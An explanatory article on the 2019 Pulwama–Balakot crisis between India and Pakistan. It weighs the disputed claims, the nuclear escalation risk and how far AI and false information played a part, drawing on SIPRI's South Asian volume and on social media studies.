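# The 2019 Pulwama–Balakot crisis as a test case for AI and nuclear escalation in South Asia

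## What happened between India and Pakistan in February 2019?

The Pulwama–Balakot crisis was a military confrontation between India and Pakistan in February and March 2019. It began when a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, a region that both countries claim. India responded by bombing a site inside Pakistan. Pakistan launched its own airstrikes the next day, and the two air forces fought over Kashmir. The confrontation eased after Pakistan returned an Indian pilot it had captured. Both states had nuclear weapons, and analysts of military artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the crisis to study how machine surveillance, faster decisions and manipulated information would affect the next one.

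### Kashmir and the two nuclear policies

The dispute over Kashmir dates from 1947, when British India split into India and Pakistan and the two new states went to war over the princely state of Jammu and Kashmir. Each has held part of it ever since. The Line of Control, a de facto border, separates the Pakistani-administered northwest from the Indian-administered southeast. The two countries fought over Kashmir again in 1965, and a third war in 1971 ended with East Pakistan becoming independent as Bangladesh. At the end of the 1980s, an insurgency against Indian rule began on the Indian side of the line. Militant groups based in Pakistan joined it, and India accuses Pakistan's army and its intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), of using these groups to wage a proxy war.

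India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. *The Pulwama Crisis* (Yusuf, 2019) counts four major crises between them from then until Pulwama: the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control; a border standoff in 2001–02; and the aftermaths of the 2008 terrorist attack on Mumbai and a 2016 attack on an Indian army base at Uri. Moeed Yusuf, a specialist in crisis diplomacy, later became Pakistan's national security adviser. *The 2019 Pulwama Crisis and India-Pakistan Deterrence Stability in the New Era* (Kurita, 2022) uses a stricter standard and calls Pulwama the first outright military crisis between the two countries in about two decades. Kurita is a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, and the study, published in English in January 2023, is useful as a third-country account because analysts in India and Pakistan have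 tended to follow their own governments' versions of these events.

India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American research institute, traces the policy from a declaration by Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee after the 1998 tests, through a draft doctrine of August 1999, to its formal adoption in January 2003. Under the summary that the Prime Minister's Office (2003) published that month, India would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. The reply would be "massive", and only a council under the prime minister could order it. As an exception, India keeps the option of answering a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons. The policy still stands. *India Reiterates Offer to Make Its Nuclear No-First-Use Commitment...* (The Indian Awaaz, 2026) reports that the Indian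 member of parliament Manish Tewari restated it at the United Nations in October 2026 and added that decisions on nuclear use must remain under human control.

Pakistan has refused to adopt a no-first-use policy. For years its officials neither endorsed nor rejected the idea, an ambiguity that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, regard as deliberate. When President Asif Ali Zardari seemed to favour no first use in 2008, the military pushed back. The plainest statement came in May 2024, when Khalid Kidwai twice told a seminar in Islamabad that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy." Kidwai, a retired general, long ran the directorate in charge of the arsenal and now advises the National Command Authority, the country's top nuclear decision-making body.

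The refusal stems from India's advantage in conventional forces, which Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to offset. Pakistan's doctrine of "full spectrum deterrence" covers everything from battlefield weapons to missiles with a range of 2,750 kilometres. Kristensen and colleagues explain that the short-range weapons are a response to "Cold Start", an alleged Indian plan for a conventional attack quick and limited enough to avoid a nuclear response from Pakistan. Kidwai has described the plan as eight or nine brigades, or roughly 32,000 to 36,000 troops, entering Pakistan within two to four days. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that India had about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026.

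Strategists call the danger in this arrangement the stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons deter all-out war and so make smaller clashes seem safer to start. In South Asia, either side could reason this way. A Pakistani planner could conclude that India will not invade over a militant attack, and an Indian planner that Pakistan will not launch a nuclear weapon over a few bombs. Pakistan has tried to reduce the room for limited conflict with battlefield nuclear weapons, which attach a nuclear risk even to a limited invasion, but some room remains. Writing about the larger conflict of May 2025, the Pakistani scholar Akhtar (2026) argues in *Stability under Pressure* that Pakistan's deterrent still prevents full-scale war but leaves "dangerous space" for limited conventional exchanges.

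### From the bombing to the pilot's return

On 14 February 2019 Adil Ahmad Dar, a young man from the Pulwama district of Indian-administered Kashmir, used a vehicle full of explosives to attack a convoy of the Central Reserve Police Force, an Indian paramilitary force. The attack killed at least 40 members of the force and was the worst in the history of the insurgency in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, an Islamist militant group based in Pakistan, soon released a video claiming responsibility.

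Pakistan condemned the bombing and denied any part in it. India replied that Jaish-e-Mohammed could not run large training camps in Pakistan without the authorities' knowledge. How far the Pakistani state was involved in this attack remains unclear. Kurita points out that the timing was bad for Pakistan, which needed foreign money and was on the watch list of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that polices terrorist financing. Being blacklisted would have cut off much of that money. India believed that this worry was restraining Pakistan, and in the first half of 2019 Indian officials saw an unusual halt in militants crossing from the Pakistani side. On this reading, a local recruit set off a crisis between two nuclear powers when the group's supposed patron did not want one. Pakistan would still bear responsibility for sheltering the group, whose ties to the ISI Kurita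 treats as strong.

Over the next twelve days the two governments threatened each other, their armies exchanged artillery fire across the Line of Control, and India suspended several travel and trade arrangements. India's general election was about two months away.

In the early hours of 26 February, several Indian Mirage 2000 fighters crossed the Line of Control and released bombs at a hilltop site near the Pakistani town of Balakot. Pakistan's military announced the raid first. India confirmed it later that day in the Ministry of External Affairs' (2019) *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019 on the Strike*. The ministry said India had struck the largest Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp because of intelligence that the group was preparing another suicide attack. It called the raid a "non-military preemptive action", meaning that India had targeted militants and not Pakistan's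 armed forces. Pakistan said that its jets had forced the Indian aircraft to retreat, that the bombs had done no damage, and that it would respond.

Pakistan responded the next day, 27 February. Its aircraft attacked six places in Indian-administered Kashmir, and Indian fighters took off to intercept them. In the dogfight that followed, a Pakistani fighter shot down an Indian MiG-21 Bison, an upgraded version of an old Soviet design. The pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, ejected and landed on the Pakistani side, where soldiers captured him. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, appealed for calm on television the same day.

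On 28 February, after reported missile threats and intense diplomacy by other countries, Khan told Pakistan's parliament that he would release the pilot, Varthaman, who returned to India on 1 March. Artillery fire along the Line of Control continued into March, but neither air force struck again.

### Why Balakot was a new step

Balakot lies in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a Pakistani province outside the disputed territory. India had not attacked any target in mainland Pakistan since the 1971 war.

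Kurita's comparison of past crises shows that earlier Indian governments had stayed within narrower limits. During the Kargil conflict, India used its air force but kept it on its own side of the Line of Control. In the summer of 2002, it bombed Pakistani soldiers who had occupied positions on the Indian side. After the Uri attack of 2016, Indian special forces raided militant camps just across the line, in Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Yusuf considers even that operation largely indistinguishable from the raids that both armies commonly made. The difference was that India announced it loudly. Pakistan denied that anything had happened, so it had nothing to retaliate for.

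The 2016 raid led both governments to go further in 2019. The Indian government had told voters that the raid would deter terrorism, and after a deadlier attack it could hardly do less. Pakistan's failure to respond in 2016 also gave India some confidence that it could strike without setting off an escalation. Pakistan's leaders concluded that a second failure to respond would suggest India could use force whenever it liked, so they sent the air force into combat against India for the first time since 1971.

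Indian aircraft had flown into Pakistani-administered Kashmir and struck mainland Pakistan from there, but the Pakistani aircraft fired from their own side and hit only Indian-administered Kashmir. The political scientist Devin Hagerty, whom Kurita quotes, judged that Pakistan had "moved a rung down the escalation ladder", the series of stages by which a conflict may grow, from rivalry to nuclear use.

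Indians and Pakistanis have drawn opposite conclusions about deterrence from the raid. Many Indian commentators, and later the army chief, said that India had called Pakistan's "nuclear bluff". Kidwai answered in February 2020 that nuclear weapons were never meant to stop a single ineffective airstrike, and that they had succeeded in keeping India from going further. The stability–instability paradox fits both accounts, because it predicts that small strikes will happen and that they will stay small. India's restraint after 27 February is therefore not enough to show whether Pakistan's nuclear weapons caused it.

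### What the two governments dispute

Neither government disputes that the group claimed the bombing, that India carried out a raid near Balakot, that Pakistan launched strikes a day later, or that India lost one MiG-21 and Pakistan returned the pilot. They disagree about almost everything that would show which side fared better.

The first dispute is over how many people the Balakot raid killed. India's Ministry of External Affairs said that it had killed "a very large number" of militants, trainers and senior commanders, but the Indian government has never published a count. Indian news reports, citing unnamed officials, put the number above 300. Pakistan said that nobody had died. Independent evidence counts against India's claim. Reporters who reached the area that day found craters and damaged trees, and villagers told them of no deaths. Later satellite images showed no clear damage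 to the buildings. India's foreign minister later acknowledged that the raid had killed no Pakistani soldiers or civilians, which leaves open whether it killed any militants. Pakistan weakened its case by keeping journalists out of the religious school at the site for weeks.

It is harder to say whether the bombs missed. Yusuf suggests that India may have wanted to do limited damage, so that the strike would impress voters but Pakistan could ignore it. Other foreign analysts suspect that India tried to hit the buildings and failed. The two explanations imply very different amounts of Indian caution, so Kurita hesitates to infer from the raid how much risk India was willing to run.

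The two countries have also disagreed about what Pakistan's strikes were meant to hit. Pakistan's military said that its pilots had deliberately aimed at open ground near Indian military sites, to show their capability without provoking further escalation. Indian officials said at the time that the pilots had tried to hit the sites and failed. The Indian position has since moved towards Pakistan's, with a later head of the Indian Air Force saying that Pakistan's counterattack had been aimed at de-escalation.

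India says that Varthaman shot down a Pakistani F-16, an American-built fighter, before losing the MiG-21. Pakistan denies losing any aircraft. The best evidence is an American count of Pakistan's F-16s. Two anonymous US defence officials told the magazine *Foreign Policy* that the count had found none missing, Bloomberg reported. A Pentagon spokesman said he was not aware of any such investigation, so the count is strong evidence but not an official finding.

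India rejected it. According to Scroll.in, the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, cited electronic signatures that identified the aircraft as an F-16 and a fragment of a missile that only an F-16 could have fired. This is good evidence that F-16s took part in the battle, which Pakistan had denied, but it doesn't show that one was shot down. India has shown no F-16 wreckage.

Pakistan's claim that it shot down a second Indian aircraft is no better supported. Its military said it had shot down two jets, the MiG-21 and a larger Su-30MKI, and that one had fallen on the Indian side of the line. It also said it had captured two pilots, then corrected the number to one. India denies losing a Su-30MKI and reportedly flew that aircraft at a public display in October. Indian air defences did shoot down one of India's own helicopters on 27 February.

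Kurita reports that third-country analysts believe India lost one MiG-21 in the dogfight and Pakistan lost no aircraft. Kurita relies on two specialists in South Asian security, Sameer Lalwani and Vipin Narang, rather than on a new inspection of the evidence. Their conclusion agrees with the American count, and neither India nor Pakistan has produced evidence that would overturn it.

### Dates and intervals

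The dates are well established. Pakistan held the pilot for two days, though Kristensen and colleagues mistakenly write that it returned him "a week later".

| Date (2019) | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Suicide bombing at Pulwama | – |
| 26 February | Indian airstrike near Balakot | 12 days |
| 27 February | Pakistani airstrikes, dogfight and capture of Varthaman | About 1 day |
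| 1 March | Varthaman's return to India | 2 days |

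## How close did the crisis come to nuclear use, and what ended it?

No public evidence shows that India or Pakistan prepared a nuclear weapon for use in February 2019. The more immediate danger was that they would fire conventional missiles at each other on the night of 27 February, after Pakistan captured the Indian pilot. Pellegrino and Lewis's *Night of Murder* argues that the crisis might well have ended in a nuclear exchange, but Yusuf and Zeb's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026) argues that Pakistan never came close to preparing for one. Most of the evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously or wrote years later, and nearly all of them had a reason to exaggerate or play down the danger.

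### The missile threats

The most detailed early account came from Reuters in March 2019. An Indian government source and a Western diplomat told Reuters that India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, spoke over a secure line to the head of the ISI, Asim Munir, on the evening of 27 February. Doval said that the pilot's capture would not stop India's campaign against militants and that India was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat in Islamabad separately said that India had threatened to fire six missiles at targets in Pakistan. The minister said Pakistan had promised to respond "three times over". Nobody suggested that the missiles would carry nuclear warheads.

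The minister's story made Pakistan look resolute. An Indian official told Reuters that India knew of no missile threat, but Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner (ambassador) to Pakistan, has since contradicted the official. In his memoir chapter *Pulwama*, Bisaria writes that Pakistan's foreign secretary was meeting the American, British and French ambassadors at 5.45 p.m. on 27 February when she paused to read out an army message warning that India had pointed nine missiles at Pakistan and might launch them that day. Around midnight, Pakistan's envoy telephoned to say that Imran Khan wanted to speak to India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Bisaria checked and replied that Modi was not available.

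Bisaria was in Delhi at the time and relies on a diplomat's reconstruction of the ambassadors' meeting. He also credits Indian threats with the pilot's release, so he has a reason to present them as serious. Kurita warns that either government may have spread the missile reports to draw in outside powers, and reading the warning to three Western ambassadors would have served that purpose. Still, India probably did issue a threat, because Indian and Pakistani officials with opposite interests both describe one. We do not know whether India would have carried it out.

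According to NDTV's *Qatal Ki Raat* (2019), Modi told an election rally in Gujarat on 21 April 2019 that a senior American official had spoken of twelve Indian missiles standing ready. Modi said it would have been a "qatal ki raat", a night of murder, if Pakistan had not announced the pilot's return. He added that this was America's claim and that he had nothing to say about it for now. This wording let him take credit for the threat with voters without confirming it.

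The threat of missile strikes was new, even as a rumour. Kurita points out that in earlier crises nobody had seriously expected missile strikes deep inside the other country except as part of a wider war with a ground invasion. Since then, India had developed conventional missiles accurate enough to use on their own.

### Nuclear signals and Pompeo's account

Pakistan came closest to a nuclear signal on 26 February, hours after the Balakot raid. Its military spokesman announced a meeting of the National Command Authority and told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means." The remark was likely to worry both India and the foreign governments that could restrain India. The authority met the next day but, for the first time in its 19-year history, issued no statement. Kurita takes the silence as a sign that Pakistan wanted to avoid a clear provocation. A Pakistani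 newspaper later reported that the meeting had chosen twelve Indian cities as targets for conventional missiles.

On 17 March the Indian Navy disclosed that a carrier group, including nuclear submarines, had moved from an exercise to full operational readiness during the crisis. India had only two nuclear-powered submarines. One of them, INS Arihant, was built to carry nuclear missiles, though it is unclear whether it was carrying any. The navy publicised its readiness a few weeks before the election, too late to influence Pakistan's decisions in February. Brigadier Imran Hassan, an official in the directorate that Kidwai used to run, wrote for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, that Pakistan saw the deployment as a move towards a pre-emptive attack. The directorate benefits when India looks reckless, but its officers would also help interpret such a move in a crisis.

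The most alarming account came almost four years later from Mike Pompeo, who was US secretary of state in 2019. *India and Pakistan came close to nuclear war, Mike Pompeo says* (2023), a BBC report carried by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, quotes his memoir. Pompeo was in Hanoi for a summit with North Korea when he was woken to speak to an Indian "counterpart", who believed Pakistan had begun to prepare its nuclear weapons for a strike and said India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked him to do nothing for the moment and contacted Pakistan's army chief, Qamar Javed Bajwa. Bajwa denied the report and, according to Pompeo, believed India was preparing nuclear weapons. American officials needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing to use them.

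If Pompeo is right, neither country was preparing for nuclear war, but each feared that the other was. His account has weaknesses. The Wire (2023), an Indian news site, pointed out that he calls his Indian counterpart "him", although India's foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj. The caller may have been Doval, since the State Department said in March 2019 that Pompeo had spoken to him. Pompeo was also a likely presidential contender, according to an agency report in The Express Tribune, *US averted Indo-Pak nuclear war* (2023), so he had something to gain from a story in which he prevented a nuclear war. Bisaria thinks that Pompeo overstated both the danger and the American role.

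### From a missile strike to nuclear use

Pellegrino and Lewis made their interactive scenario for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. It follows the real crisis up to the pilot's capture and then becomes fictional, with India carrying out the missile strike.

1. India fires about six BrahMos cruise missiles with conventional warheads. This did not happen. The BrahMos has a range of 290 kilometres and flies at 2.8 times the speed of sound, so even a distant target would be about six minutes away.
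2. Pakistan's leaders have to decide whether the strike is limited or the start of a larger surprise attack. This is conjecture, although they had faced a similar problem the day before. Yusuf and Zeb note that Pakistan believed the aircraft India sent to Balakot were dual-capable, meaning that they could carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons. Pakistan's leaders waited for daylight to see what India had done.
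3. Pakistan moves its nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them. These include the short-range Nasr, designed for use against Indian troops, and the Shaheen, which can reach Indian cities. Pellegrino and Lewis think that Pakistan "would almost certainly" do this, but no public evidence shows that it did so in 2019.
4. India learns of the movement and has to judge whether Pakistan is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. This is conjecture.
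5. India concludes that a launch is imminent and strikes first. This is also conjecture, and a nuclear first strike would break India's no-first-use policy. Pellegrino and Lewis quote a former Indian national security adviser, Shivshankar Menon, who wrote that India might find striking first useful if it were certain that an adversary was about to launch.
6. A nuclear exchange follows. A hundred weapons of the size dropped on Hiroshima could put enough soot into the atmosphere to damage harvests and leave two billion people at risk of starvation.

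In *Night of Murder*, an essay published with the scenario, Lewis emphasises how little time leaders would have. A Shaheen fired from Pakistan would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and a new Indian missile, the Pralay, would reach Islamabad in less than six, whereas a Soviet missile needed about thirty minutes to reach the United States. But flight times limit only what leaders can do after a launch. If Pakistan had moved its missiles without firing them, India would still have had time to make telephone calls, as it did on 27 February. Lewis answers that an attacker has the best chance of success before the other side's missiles leave their bases, so India might feel pressure to act even earlier.

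Kurita doubts that Pakistan would mistake a few Indian missiles for an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal. India cannot reliably destroy it and would have little reason to try early in a crisis that might still end peacefully. Hassan disagrees, writing that Pakistan could easily have seen even a conventional missile strike as a pre-emptive or nuclear attack.

Kurita worries much more about a ground invasion. Pakistan would then fear for its nuclear weapons and might move them. India could mistake this for preparation to use them and try to destroy them with conventional missiles. Pakistan would then have to use its weapons or risk losing them. This is close to the sequence that Pellegrino and Lewis describe, but it starts with a ground invasion, and India sent no ground troops into Pakistan in 2019.

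### The argument that nuclear use was never close

Yusuf and Zeb examine Pakistan's conduct in five crises: the 2001–02 standoff, the aftermaths of the Mumbai and Uri attacks, the 2019 crisis and the May 2025 conflict. They find that none involved nuclear threats "truly intended to signal plans or preparations to actually employ nuclear weapons". India and Pakistan normally keep their arsenals in a state that requires several preparatory steps before use, and no public evidence shows that Pakistan began taking those steps in any of the five crises. Yusuf and Zeb regard most of what analysts call nuclear signalling as "noise", intended mainly to warn India and outside powers, above all the United States.

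They also find that nuclear signalling has decreased. In May 2002 Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. Earlier that year Kidwai had said that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if it lost a large part of its territory or forces, was economically strangled, or was politically destabilised from outside. In 2019 Pakistan held one meeting of its National Command Authority and said almost nothing about it.

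Yusuf served in Pakistan's government from 2019 to 2022, which gave him access to the people who made these decisions and a stake in Pakistan's reputation as a responsible nuclear power. The study favours Pakistan in places, for example by repeating the country's poorly supported claim to have hit a second Indian jet. But in May 2019, before he joined the government, Yusuf had already called the nuclear risk "extremely low", while describing the escalation as unprecedented.

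Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani decision-makers saw no real threat that India would put nuclear warheads on its missiles, but Pompeo writes in his memoir that Bajwa believed India was preparing nuclear weapons. Either Bajwa exaggerated his fears to get the Americans to restrain India, which would fit Yusuf and Zeb's theory, or one of the two accounts is wrong.

Even if Yusuf and Zeb are right about what Pakistan's leaders intended, this only partly answers Lewis, who is concerned about inadvertent escalation, in which error or misreading causes a conflict to grow when neither side intends it to. Yusuf and Zeb describe a near miss of this kind. During the Mumbai attacks of 2008, a jailed al-Qaeda operative telephoned Pakistan's president, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened an attack. Pakistan's military made extra preparations, and hours passed before the US secretary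 of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the call was a hoax.

### How the crisis ended

After the dogfight, India's government risked ending the crisis worse off than it began, with an election approaching. The pilot's return gave it something to show voters. Yusuf and Zeb report that Bajwa proposed the release and Khan agreed, because Pakistan had made its point and wanted to offer Modi a way out. Bisaria attributes the release to Indian pressure. India had told the United States and Britain that it would escalate if Pakistan harmed the pilot, and overnight their envoys reported that Pakistan would send him back. In 2019 Yusuf wrote that the United States had persuaded Pakistan to announce the release. These explanations are compatible, since Pakistan could both benefit from releasing the pilot and fear the consequences of keeping him.

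American policy had changed abruptly by then. After the Pulwama bombing, the US national security adviser, John Bolton, had supported India's right to self-defence, and after Balakot American officials urged Pakistan not to retaliate. Pakistan struck anyway, without informing Washington. The United States then put pressure on both sides. Reuters reported that Bolton spoke to Doval by telephone during the night of 27–28 February, and that American officials wanted the pilot released quickly and an assurance from India that it would withdraw the missile threat. The crown prince of Abu Dhabi spoke to both prime ministers, and Saudi Arabia and China also urged restraint. Kurita finds the role of outsiders hard to assess, because the United States sent no senior officials back and forth as it had in earlier crises. But Modi and Khan did not speak to each other, so American officials were at least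 useful as go-betweens.

Both governments could claim success. India had bombed mainland Pakistan and recovered its pilot, while Pakistan had retaliated, shot down a jet and made a public gesture of peace. Both had also acted in ways that allowed for this outcome. Another Stimson Center essay notes that when each government announced its airstrike, it said it had tried to avoid civilian casualties. Pakistan's leaders had waited for daylight before responding to Balakot. According to a Pakistani account that Yusuf and Zeb cite, Pakistani pilots had three more Indian jets in range but were under orders not to fire.

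Both governments showed some skill in limiting their attacks and looking for a way to stop, but they were also lucky in things they couldn't control. Hassan acknowledges that further escalation would have been likely if the Balakot raid had killed civilians. Villagers assaulted Varthaman before Pakistani soldiers reached him. If the villagers had killed him, Pakistan would have lost the chance to defuse the crisis by returning him. India might also have escalated, as it threatened to do after his capture if Pakistan harmed him.

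Later evidence could make the 2019 crisis look more dangerous. Lewis recalls that Robert McNamara, US defence secretary during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, learned only decades afterwards that Soviet nuclear weapons had already been in Cuba. An American invasion, which McNamara had already thought dangerous, would almost certainly have met a nuclear response.

### The lessons each side drew

In March 2020 India's army chief said that Balakot had shown how a country could gain the upper hand in "short cycles of conflict that do not necessarily lead to war" if it managed escalation skilfully. India's air chief said that the air force could strike targets like Balakot and still control escalation. Neither chief took much account of the night of 27 February, when India had lost a jet and was reportedly threatening to fire missiles.

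Kidwai, speaking in London a month before the army chief, drew the opposite lesson and credited Pakistan's nuclear weapons with India's restraint. The News International's *Lt Gen (r) Kidwai warns India not to take Pakistan's nuclear capability as a bluff* also quotes him as saying that the Indian military had drawn "some very wrong conclusions". He said Pakistan's policy in a limited conflict was "quid pro quo plus", which means answering an attack with greater force. Kidwai had spent years building the arsenal he was defending. The pilot's return and American pressure could also explain why India stopped.

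These lessons leave both militaries willing to use force again. According to the Stimson Center essay, India expects its stronger conventional forces to keep a conflict limited, while Pakistan expects its nuclear weapons to do so. The essay still calls fears of a swift slide into nuclear war overblown. Kidwai predicted that the two countries would "lurch from one crisis to the other" until a third party intervened. Another crisis followed in May 2025, when India fired missiles into Pakistan.

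## What did SIPRI's volume on AI take from the crisis, and did false information drive escalation?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a volume on AI and nuclear risk in South Asia in April 2020, fourteen months after the crisis. The volume mentions the crisis directly only twice. In one of them, the Pakistani analyst Saima Aman Sial writes that the crisis showed how manipulated information can lead to escalation. The evidence for this is weak. Both governments made false or doubtful claims in February 2019, and India's may have made it harder for its leaders to back down. But no public evidence shows that false information caused either government to attack.

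### The project and the Colombo workshop

SIPRI, which studies armaments and arms control, ran a two-year project on how AI might affect strategic stability, meaning each side's confidence that the other cannot undermine its nuclear deterrent. It published volumes on the Euro-Atlantic region and East Asia in 2019, the South Asian volume in April 2020 and a final report in June 2020.

The South Asian volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020), contains eight essays by authors from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Russia and the Netherlands. The subjects range from Russia's missile forces to a proposed ban on autonomous weapons. Petr Topychkanov, a Russian researcher at SIPRI, edited the volume and wrote one of the essays and the conclusion.

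The essays grew out of presentations at a workshop in Colombo, Sri Lanka, on 25–26 February 2019. India bombed the site near Balakot early on the second day, and the Indian and Pakistani air forces fought the next day. The timing helps explain why the volume has so little about the crisis, but the contributors had more than a year to revise their work. Sial's chapter discusses an Indian anti-satellite test from March 2019 and cites an article about the crisis from that May.

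### Two references to the crisis

The first reference is in the cyberwarfare passage of Sial's chapter. Sial, who then worked at the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, warns that attackers could spread misinformation through social media with deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. She then writes that the crisis "demonstrated how information manipulation can lead to escalation". She does not say what the manipulation was or whom it misled. She also does not claim that anyone used a deepfake in 2019, though the preceding sentence about deepfakes could easily give readers that impression.

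The second reference is in the conclusion, where Topychkanov notes that both sides flew dual-capable aircraft, and that India and Pakistan are so close together that each has only minutes to assess an event and respond. Neither passage mentions any use of AI in the crisis. The name Balakot does not appear in the volume. In his own essay, Topychkanov considers what AI might do at each stage of an escalation ladder, but he does not test the ladder against the events of 2019.

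The final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), does not mention the crisis in its executive summary or in its discussion of how a state might react to a rival's progress in AI.

In SIPRI's South Asian volume, the contributors did not accept that AI could cause a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in the foreseeable future, because neither country had many military applications of it. India's main military AI laboratory had worked on strategic systems for about two decades, but the two Indian contributors named nothing it had produced that was directly related to nuclear forces. Pakistan's programmes were even less visible. Most contributors still expected AI to affect strategic stability eventually. It could give each side better warning of an attack, but also make each side doubt that its weapons would survive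 one.

Boulanin and colleagues found it "hard to imagine how AI technology alone could be the determining trigger" for nuclear use. They thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. They also warned that AI could do harm before it worked, because a government might react to what it believed a rival's AI could do. SIPRI's 2020 yearbook judged that war had never been the probable outcome in South Asia in 2019.

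Part of this caution depended on the technology of the time. Boulanin and colleagues expected the latest advances in AI to take many years, "if not decades", to become military capabilities, but they overestimated the delay. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution, writes that the May 2025 conflict made visible India and Pakistan's integration of AI into their militaries. The point about poor communication has held up better because it does not depend on how advanced the technology is.

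### Whether AI played a part in 2019

Sial later made a much stronger claim in a commentary for CISS, writing that AI-driven technologies "have played a crucial role" in crises from Pulwama and Balakot onwards, and that "AI-powered disinformation campaigns" made the 2019 crisis worse. In 2020 she had called this information manipulation, and she offers no new evidence that it was AI-powered. She does not name an AI system that either side used in 2019, or identify any AI-made content from the crisis.

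The commentary's other examples do not show that AI was used in the crisis. Two came after it: a Pakistani army course on AI and electronic warfare that began in 2020, and an army centre for emerging technologies that opened in 2022. The Indian examples are military doctrines from 2017 and 2018, which describe what India's armed forces hoped to do, not what they had in service. The commentary also cites the Indian BrahMos missile that flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan in March 2022, which India called an accident. Sial asks what might have happened if AI had run Pakistan's air defences, which implies that it did not.

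Whether anyone used AI in 2019 depends partly on what counts as AI. Topychkanov's volume defines it broadly, as a set of computing techniques for solving problems that previously required human thought. Maaike Verbruggen, a Dutch researcher, points out in one of its essays that air defence systems have recognised targets automatically for decades. By that standard, some equipment on both sides probably contained AI. Sial's chapter mentions a "fully automated" system that lets Pakistan's leaders monitor their strategic forces around the clock, but Topychkanov could not establish how much AI it used. None of this shows that AI changed a decision in February 2019.

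Sial's claim is more plausible about social media. She writes that algorithms amplified false claims, including exaggerated reports of battle damage. In 2019, social media companies used machine learning to choose which posts to show people, and such systems can favor posts that provoke anger. To show that this affected the crisis, researchers would have to compare what people saw with what they would have seen without the algorithms, and Sial cites no such comparison.

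### What Sial's source says

Sial cites only Yusuf's May 2019 article for the sentence in the 2020 volume. In that article, Yusuf describes governments misreading each other and says that Modi exaggerated the damage at Balakot to win favour with voters, but does not discuss social media, disinformation or fabricated material.

According to Yusuf, India and the United States appear to have assumed that Pakistan would see the raid as symbolic and let it pass, as it had in 2016. Pakistan read too much into American support for India. Before the raid, Pakistan had asked for a call between its foreign minister and Pompeo, but a bureaucratic delay in Washington held it up. Some people in Pakistan wondered whether the Americans were deliberately giving India time to attack. These serious misreadings contributed to the escalation, but they did not require anyone to lie. Pakistan drew a wrong conclusion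 from a real delay and real statements of support.

Modi's exaggeration is better evidence for Sial's argument. After India lost a jet and a pilot, the opposition demanded an explanation. Yusuf argues that stopping at that point would have meant defeat, which may be why India threatened to fire missiles. The exaggeration probably added to the pressure, because a setback is more embarrassing for a government that has just announced a great success. But losing the pilot would have been a political disaster even if India had described the raid accurately.

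India's claims cannot explain why Pakistan retaliated. Pakistan's military rejected them from the start, and its leaders worried about repeating the restraint of 2016.

False claims may have helped to end the crisis. India told its voters that it had killed many militants and shot down an F-16, and being able to claim a victory may have reduced its need to keep fighting. If either government deliberately spread the reports of missile threats, as Kurita thinks possible, that manipulation may also have helped by drawing in the United States.

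The nuclear scare that Pompeo describes was the mistake that could have done the most harm. Sial could not have known about it, because Pompeo's memoir came out almost three years after the SIPRI volume. Nothing in Pompeo's account shows that anybody planted the false reports.

### Anger on Twitter and YouTube

Verbruggen's essay explains more clearly than Sial's how false information might escalate a conflict. Fake satellite images, such as images of moving missile launchers, could deceive military officers directly. False information could also anger the public, and networks of automated accounts could make that anger look more widespread than it was, putting pressure on leaders to retaliate. No fabricated image is known to have deceived either government in 2019. Public anger is easier to study because so much of it was online.

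To find out who called for escalation and who called for peace, Tyagi, Field and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Analysis of Polarization on Indian and Pakistani Social Media*, collected 2.5 million tweets that 567,000 users posted between 14 February and 4 March 2019. They first chose a few hashtags that were clearly peaceful or aggressive, and scored the peaceful ones +1 and the aggressive ones −1. A computer program then scored other hashtags by how often they appeared with each kind. A hashtag that appeared three times with a peaceful one and once with an aggressive one would score (3 − 1) ÷ 4, or +0.5. The researchers averaged the scores of the hashtags in each person's tweets to estimate that person's position, and could follow how it changed from day to day.

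The method classed 14% of users and 25% of tweets as favouring aggression. Politicians from Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) called for escalation more than those from other parties.

These figures are rough. Two people read a sample of 100 users' tweets, each from a single day, and the program agreed with their judgement about peace and aggression in only 57% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers also found the tweets by searching for terms that included "IndiaWantsRevenge", so the sample probably has a higher share of people with strong opinions than the public did. The finding about the BJP is more useful than the percentages because it compares politicians within the same sample. It suggests that the governing party was encouraging calls for escalation, which is different from giving in to them.

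By contrast, a study of YouTube comments found that support for peace peaked around 27 February, when tension between the two countries was highest. Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2020), in *Hope Speech Detection*, gathered about two million comments on 2,890 videos about the crisis and analysed the 921,235 in English. They counted phrases that supported war or peace, and trained a program to find "hope speech", meaning comments that might calm hostility.

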